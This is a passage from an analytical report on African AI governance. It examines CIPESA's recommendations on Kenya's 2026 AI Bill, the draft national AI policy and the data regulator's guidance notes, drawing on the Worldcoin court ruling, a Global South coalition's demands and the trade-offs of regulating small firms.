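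In *Everything AI*, a newspaper column addressed to the ministry in charge, Sagomba asks for a follow-up policy with enforceable standards, budget lines and institutional responsibilities, which is close to Kimumwe's list. According to United Nations in Zimbabwe's *Zimbabwe Unveils 2026–2030 AI Strategy to Advance Inclusive Digital Transformation*, President Emmerson Mnangagwa also called for legal safeguards when he launched the strategy, so campaigners have a public statement to hold him to.

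### Laws now or later

As a first remedy, Kimumwe wants countries to work towards AI-specific laws that define the technology for local conditions, and towards oversight bodies with clear mandates, guaranteed resources and protection from political interference.

Other African groups called for binding rules as soon as the continental strategy appeared. In MISA's *Open Letter to the AU Heads of State and Government* (2024), dated 22 July, a coalition led by the Media Institute of Southern Africa and the civic technology group Pollicy welcomed the strategy but warned that its success depended on member states turning it into "binding national policies". The signatories included Mozilla, the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative and Chinasa T. Okolo, who had been a consulting expert on the strategy. CIPESA is not among them, but its later work makes much the same demand.

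Kenya's government prefers to start with non-binding rules. Its strategy and roadmap provide for guidance, voluntary standards and co-regulation by government and industry. An AI act would follow once AI has matured in the country. In the meantime, companies would test products in regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials that show officials what rules they need. Vellum notes that Britain and Singapore have also avoided a comprehensive AI law.

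There is a good case for this order, because a law that takes two years to pass may define AI in terms that are already out of date, and amending it takes longer than rewriting a guideline. The evolving nature of AI, which Kimumwe cites as a reason to legislate, is an equally good reason to wait.

The main problem with waiting is that AI systems can harm people in the meantime. Voluntary standards also work worst where CIPESA's concerns are greatest, because a police force that wants to track protesters is unlikely to adopt limits voluntarily. "Once AI has matured" sets no date or test, so a government can postpone the law indefinitely. Kenya's ICT minister, William Kabogo, seemed to want a law sooner than his own strategy provided for. He promised at the launch to send an AI bill to Parliament within four months.

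Binding rules don't necessarily hold back the use of AI either. According to the Kenyan roadmap, the lack of strong AI-specific governance limits adoption in the public sector and in regulated industries, where errors could damage public trust. The University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) also describes the lack of responsive regulation as an obstacle to adoption.

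A government could combine the two approaches. Kenya's strategy already includes a mandatory ethical impact assessment for AI in the public sector and a way for citizens to complain. Parliament could put those measures into law first and leave uses such as farming chatbots to voluntary standards for now. This would protect people from the most serious uses sooner than a comprehensive law that takes years to draft. The measures would still need a regulator with a budget. Kimumwe's account of data protection shows that countries can pass a law and then fail to fund the body that enforces it.

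### The Global South coalition's demands

In July 2026 CIPESA published and endorsed a joint statement by the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, a coalition it belongs to. The statement is addressed to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum established in 2025. It focuses more on the companies and countries that supply AI than on the African governments that buy it. It argues that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while poorer countries provide cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water.

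CIPESA says the statement reflects concerns it has consistently raised, and the two do share a commitment to human rights, corporate accountability and public investment. But several of the coalition's demands go well beyond CIPESA's own proposals:

| The coalition's demand | CIPESA's nearest proposal of its own |
|---|---|
| A global moratorium on the sale and use of AI that poses a high risk to human rights, including remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons | National bans on social scoring and on using biometrics to sort people by sensitive traits, with judicial oversight of live facial recognition by police |
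| A binding UN treaty that holds multinational companies accountable for abuses in their supply chains | Disclosure of training data sources and independent audits of high-impact systems |
| Global funding for locally led AI infrastructure in poorer countries | Investment by African governments in digital infrastructure |
| A "CERN for AI", meaning a shared public computing facility for researchers, on the model of the European physics laboratory | Local cloud capacity and public digital platforms |
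| "Development sovereignty" over data that crosses borders | Common African data rules and trade agreements that prevent unnecessary restrictions on data flows |

The funding demand applies the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" from climate negotiations. Under this principle, all countries share a problem, but more of the cost falls on those that did most to cause it and can best afford to pay.

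CIPESA and the coalition have different priorities on data. In an article on digital trade, CIPESA argued that fragmented national rules raise costs for African businesses and that data should move more freely between countries. The coalition gives more weight to each country's freedom to set its own terms and to the right of communities to control how others reuse their data. A government could try to do both, for example by letting data move freely within Africa while limiting transfers to foreign technology companies, but CIPESA doesn't mention the tension in its introduction to the statement.

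Kimumwe's questions about money and responsibility also apply to these demands. The coalition doesn't estimate the cost of the computing facility or name a body that would enforce the moratorium. The UN forum it addresses is for governments to discuss cooperation and share good practice, so any binding commitment would have to come from elsewhere.

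## What CIPESA asked Kenya to change in its AI rules in 2026

Kenya was working on three sets of AI rules in 2026: a bill in the Senate, a government policy and two guidance notes from its data protection regulator. CIPESA sent written comments on the policy and the notes, and published articles criticising the bill.

### A bill, a policy and two guidance notes

Only the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu, would create new legal duties. It would set up an independent Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). The President would appoint the Commissioner, with Parliament's approval, from three candidates nominated by the Public Service Commission.

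The Bill sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk. It would prohibit systems that pose severe threats. High-risk systems include those used in healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. Anyone who provides or deploys a high-risk system would first have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights, and the Commissioner would list it in a public register. The limited-risk and minimal-risk tiers carry lighter duties.

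The most serious offences carry a fine of up to KSh 5 million (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both. The maximum fine is the same for a Nairobi startup as for Meta. In the text reproduced by the law firm Oraro, deploying a high-risk system without a risk assessment is an offence, but the list of offences doesn't include deploying one without a human rights impact assessment, which CIPESA wants to make compulsory for such systems.

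The Bill had its first reading on 2 April 2026, and a Senate committee was due to report by 2 May. On 10 August, Mzalendo's tracking page, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), still listed the Bill as awaiting a second reading, with no recorded vote. Afriwise's *Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* explains that the National Assembly must also consider the Bill because it concerns county governments.

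The ICT ministry's draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy was open for comment until 4 August 2026. Techpoint Africa reports that it would also apply to foreign companies whose AI systems are used in Kenya. *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape*, by Issaias and Khaoma, describes the draft's plan to amend several existing laws.

The two guidance notes are drafts from the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), dated July 2026. One covers AI and the other emerging technologies such as cloud computing and biometric recognition. They explain how the Data Protection Act applies, so they are enforceable only where the Act supports them. Consultation on the emerging technologies note closed on 17 August, according to Digital Policy Alert.

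### The Worldcoin judgment

CIPESA draws on a High Court ruling about Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency and digital identity project, to argue for checks before deployment. Worldcoin's operators scanned people's irises and faces with a device called the Orb and gave them tokens worth about KSh 7,000. CIPIT's *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination* reports that more than 350,000 Kenyans registered within a week of the launch.

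Katiba Institute and four other organisations took the companies to court. In Kenya Law's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation* (2025), decided on 5 May 2025, Justice Roselyne Aburili found that the companies had not carried out the data protection impact assessment that the Act required. She also found that people's consent was invalid, because the companies had induced it with tokens and had not properly explained the risks. She found no evidence that the companies had met the legal conditions for sending the data abroad.

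The judge gave the companies seven days to delete the data under the Data Commissioner's supervision. The regulator has since said the companies erased all of it, according to RegTech Africa. The judge also allowed the organisations to sue even though none of their own data was involved. Only the people whose data a company holds can complain to the regulator, so the ruling gives campaigners another way to challenge a biometric system.

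CIPESA argues that the case shows the need for oversight before deployment. The ruling supports this, since deletion came only after hundreds of thousands of people had handed over their scans. But the Act already required an assessment, and the companies carried on even after the regulator told them in June 2022 to restrict their processing. A duty to file the assessment in advance would have exposed the breach sooner, but the regulator would still have needed a quick way to make the companies stop.

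### The submission on the draft policy

In August 2026 CIPESA sent its recommendations to the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy. Its main complaint was duplication. In *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*, Raylenne Kambua notes that the draft promises a new AI law and an AI Council without mentioning the Bill already before the Senate. Kenya could end up with a Council, an AI Commissioner and a Data Commissioner sharing responsibility for the same system. CIPESA wants one coherent framework, but Kambua doesn't say which of the two new bodies CIPESA would keep.

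CIPESA also doubts that the proposed Council would be independent. It wants the Council to have explicit powers to audit systems, obtain information and enforce compliance, and to report directly to Parliament. A council that answered to a minister might have to criticise systems that the minister's colleagues had bought. The Bill has a milder version of this problem, because the President could remove the AI Commissioner on the recommendation of the Cabinet Secretary, the minister in charge, though only on listed grounds and after an investigation by the Public Service Commission.

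CIPESA's other requests include:

- compulsory human rights and gender impact assessments for high-risk systems
- clear rules on who is liable when an AI system harms someone
- fair labour standards for data annotators and content moderators, and a part for them in high-level policy discussions
- a seat for civil society on the policy's steering committee
- independent checks on what AI companies disclose about energy, water, emissions and electronic waste

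Aligning the policy with the Bill would meet some of these requests, because the Bill requires human rights impact assessments and gives civil society a seat on an advisory committee. However, the steering committee would make the decisions, not the advisory committee.

### The comments on the guidance notes

CIPESA's later comments on the guidance notes are more specific, and readers can check most of them against the drafts. Several describe real gaps, but others understate what the drafts contain.

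The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's draft *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) bans live biometric surveillance without legal authority. CIPESA says that because the ban covers only live surveillance, it leaves the analysis of stored face and iris images unregulated. But the note also requires an impact assessment, strict access controls and either explicit consent or a basis in law for any AI-enabled biometric recognition. CIPESA's stronger proposal is that organisations should submit their assessments to the regulator before they process any biometric data. The draft generally lets them keep the assessments on file for inspection.

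For the emerging technologies note, CIPESA proposes a complete ban on live remote biometric identification in public spaces. It also says police should need a judge's warrant to use remote biometric identification. The two demands are compatible only if police are exempt from the ban or the warrant rule is meant for searches of stored images, and CIPESA doesn't specify which in its summary.

CIPESA argues that rules aimed at business software would miss the AI that most affects public debate, the recommender systems that rank posts on social media. The draft AI note covers these systems in part, by requiring an impact assessment for consumer recommendation engines, according to PPC Land's *Kenya forces impact assessments on recommendation engines and 7 other AI uses*. But a data protection assessment mainly covers what a platform infers about its users, so a feed that handles data lawfully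 could pass even if it spreads a false election result to millions of people. The regular audits CIPESA requested would address this only if the auditors also examined what the feed promotes.

The gap on elections is clearer, because the table of high-risk uses in Kenya's draft note has no political category. CIPESA wants the table to include political communication, voter micro-targeting (tailoring messages to small groups of voters) and synthetic political media before the 2027 general election. It points out that major data protection laws treat political opinion as sensitive data. The note's definition of sensitive data includes "conscience" and "belief" but doesn't name political opinion, so an explicit category would help.

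The Bill would also make it an offence to create or share AI-generated content that uses a person's likeness without explicit consent, if the content is likely to cause harm or misinformation. Like the deepfake ban CIPESA proposed in 2025, this could cover satire, because politicians are unlikely to consent to ridicule. The Cabinet Secretary could make exceptions for legitimate uses, but the protection of satire would then depend on a member of the government. Neither of CIPESA's published summaries of its submissions asks for an exception in the law itself.

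CIPESA also warns against leaving government and security agencies outside oversight. The AI note applies to public and private bodies, and it requires specific statutory authority and independent oversight for AI in law enforcement. But a guidance note cannot remove any exemption that the Act gives security agencies, which would take a change in the law.

CIPESA says the note protects only end users, not data workers. This is too strong, because the draft lists AI monitoring of employees as high-risk, and that includes employers tracking annotators' clicks. Naming annotators and moderators would still make the protection harder to overlook.

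### Data across borders

CIPESA's comments on the guidance notes also reflect its support for freer data flows within Africa. CIPESA would allow data localisation only where a specific statute requires it. Africa exported $41.3 billion of digitally delivered services in 2024, about 1% of the world total, and CIPESA wants that share to grow.

CIPESA fears that the AI note's rules on foreign transfers could lead to blanket data localisation. The draft is less restrictive, since it lets organisations send personal data to countries with adequate protection, or to other countries under safeguards such as contractual clauses. These checks are costly, especially for small firms, but they also protect people. In the Worldcoin judgment, which CIPESA welcomes, the court enforced the same part of the Act.

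The second note is more worrying. The *Guidance Note on Emerging Technologies* (2026) from the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) tells organisations handling data tied to strategic government functions to check whether "applicable law or policy" requires them to keep it in Kenya. The word "policy" would let a ministry restrict cloud services without going to Parliament. But Captain Compliance's *Kenya's ODPC Issues 2026 Cross-Border Transfer Guidance* notes that the Act and its regulations already require localisation for the "strategic interests of the state". The ODPC could define that phrase narrowly in its guidance, but it couldn't abolish the requirement.

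### A health insurance premium, step by step

The premiums of Kenya's Social Health Authority are one of CIPESA's examples of automated assessments that need extra safeguards. Suppose a market trader has no payslip, so software estimates her income from her house and possessions. She earns KSh 12,000 a month, but the software estimates KSh 20,000. If the premium were 3% of income, she would pay KSh 600 instead of KSh 360. (The method and figures are invented to show how the safeguards would work.)

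1. **Impact assessment.** Before launch, the authority might find that a record of past loans adds little accuracy and stop using it.
2. **Equity assessment.** The authority would test the software on households whose incomes it already knows. If the software overestimated widows' incomes by 40% and other people's by 5%, the authority could correct the formula before charging anyone.
3. **Published method.** The trader could see that her house had raised her premium, and outside researchers could test the formula for errors.
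4. **Human review.** The trader would appeal with her sales records. A reviewer who could only confirm that the software had run properly would leave the premium at KSh 600. CIPESA wants one who can reduce it to KSh 360.

The equity assessment may matter most, because an appeal helps only people who know they can make one. Publishing the method may lead some people to hide possessions that raise their premiums. The authority could reduce this risk by publishing the factors and test results but not the exact weight of each factor.

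The AI note already calls for a reviewer with authority to reverse or change an automated decision. But neither its high-risk table nor its list of uses that need an impact assessment mentions public insurance or benefits. The general rule on automated decisions with significant effects would probably cover premiums, but adding them to the list would remove the doubt.

### Balancing innovation or stopping harmful systems

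Two CIPESA articles from 2026 reach different conclusions, though both begin with the statistic that 42.1% of Kenyan internet users surveyed use AI tools, the highest rate in the world.

Kambua believes Kenya's laws lag behind its use of AI. Her article draws on CIPESA's 2025 country report, *Navigating the Implications of AI on Digital Democracy in Kenya*, which found no compulsory algorithmic impact assessments, weak limits on facial recognition and few measures against AI-generated election misinformation. She supports the report's call for a comprehensive AI law and a national council with enforcement powers. But she warns that overly restrictive rules could slow local innovation and deprive Kenyans of AI's benefits.

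Brian Byaruhanga thinks this framing is wrong. He argues that the 42.1% measures Kenya's consumption of foreign AI, and that foreign capital, undersea cable bottlenecks and the loss of skilled workers threaten Kenyan innovation more than regulation does. He considers the institutions that would enforce an AI law the main problem, citing the internet disruption during the June 2024 protests and at least 82 abductions and enforced disappearances documented by the national human rights commission.

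Byaruhanga blames the state for the disruption, while telecoms companies blamed damaged undersea cables. Network monitors confirmed the disruption, but not its cause. The documented abductions are stronger grounds for distrust.

Byaruhanga wants an independent authority that can halt or redesign an AI deployment, and says the Bill fails to create one. He is right that no clause expressly lets the Commissioner suspend a system. But the Bill does create an independent office that can issue "enforcement notices, orders or directives", which could plausibly include an order to stop. A company could dispute that reading in court, so an explicit power would be safer. The Data Commissioner can already order an organisation to stop processing personal data unlawfully, but that power wouldn't cover a harmful system that handles data lawfully.

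His claim that the Bill provides no oversight of recommender systems is less accurate. The Bill defines AI to include systems that produce recommendations, so platforms would have to disclose how their systems work. They would face stricter duties only if regulations classified recommender systems as high-risk.

The AI Commissioner could also delegate any power to another regulator created by an Act of Parliament, which supports Byaruhanga's distrust of the enforcers. That might include the Communications Authority, which he says suspended the messaging service Telegram. A power to halt AI systems could also be misused, for example to shut down a chatbot that helps people follow government spending. Published reasons, time limits and a quick appeal to a court would reduce this risk, but the Bill leaves the appeals mechanism to the Commissioner's own office.

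### The burden on small firms

Critics say the Bill copies European rules into a smaller and poorer market. TechCabal's *Kenya's AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) says it borrows heavily from the European Union's AI Act, and Vellum's *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* reports that some technology policy stakeholders considered it premature.

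The Bill's treatment of agriculture illustrates the objection. If three developers run an app that identifies crop diseases, it could be classed as a high-risk system. They would then have to carry out a risk assessment and a human rights impact assessment, keep five years of records and prepare an annual compliance report. A large company can give this work to its lawyers, but a small one may have to take a developer off the product. Regulations could exclude such apps, but the developers can't yet know whether they will.

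The Standard's *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill* suggests exempting startups with turnover below KSh 100 million from full compliance audits. This would help the crop app, but it could also exempt a small lender whose software wrongly rejects thousands of people, so the number of people affected and the harm an error could cause are better tests than turnover alone.

CIPESA's most practical proposal for easing compliance is to simplify the templates for registration and data protection impact assessments. This would save time on paperwork, but companies would still have to pay for testing a model and for a specialist to interpret the results. CIPESA's other proposals would add gender and equity assessments, labels for some synthetic media and published summaries of impact assessments. Some of these would apply only to particular systems, but CIPESA doesn't estimate what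 they would cost a small company. A single assessment covering privacy, equality and other rights would probably save more than a shorter form for each one.

Byaruhanga accepts that worries about over-regulation and censorship are valid but considers the lack of a power to halt deployments more serious. This concern is a stronger argument for controls on police cameras or social media feeds than for extra duties on a crop app.

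There is no public sign so far that Kenya has adopted any of CIPESA's recommendations. CIPESA was responding to the published drafts, so any matches between them and its requests, such as a reviewer who can reverse decisions, aren't evidence of its influence. The final texts will be a better test, especially if they add political uses to the high-risk table or require organisations to file biometric impact assessments in advance.
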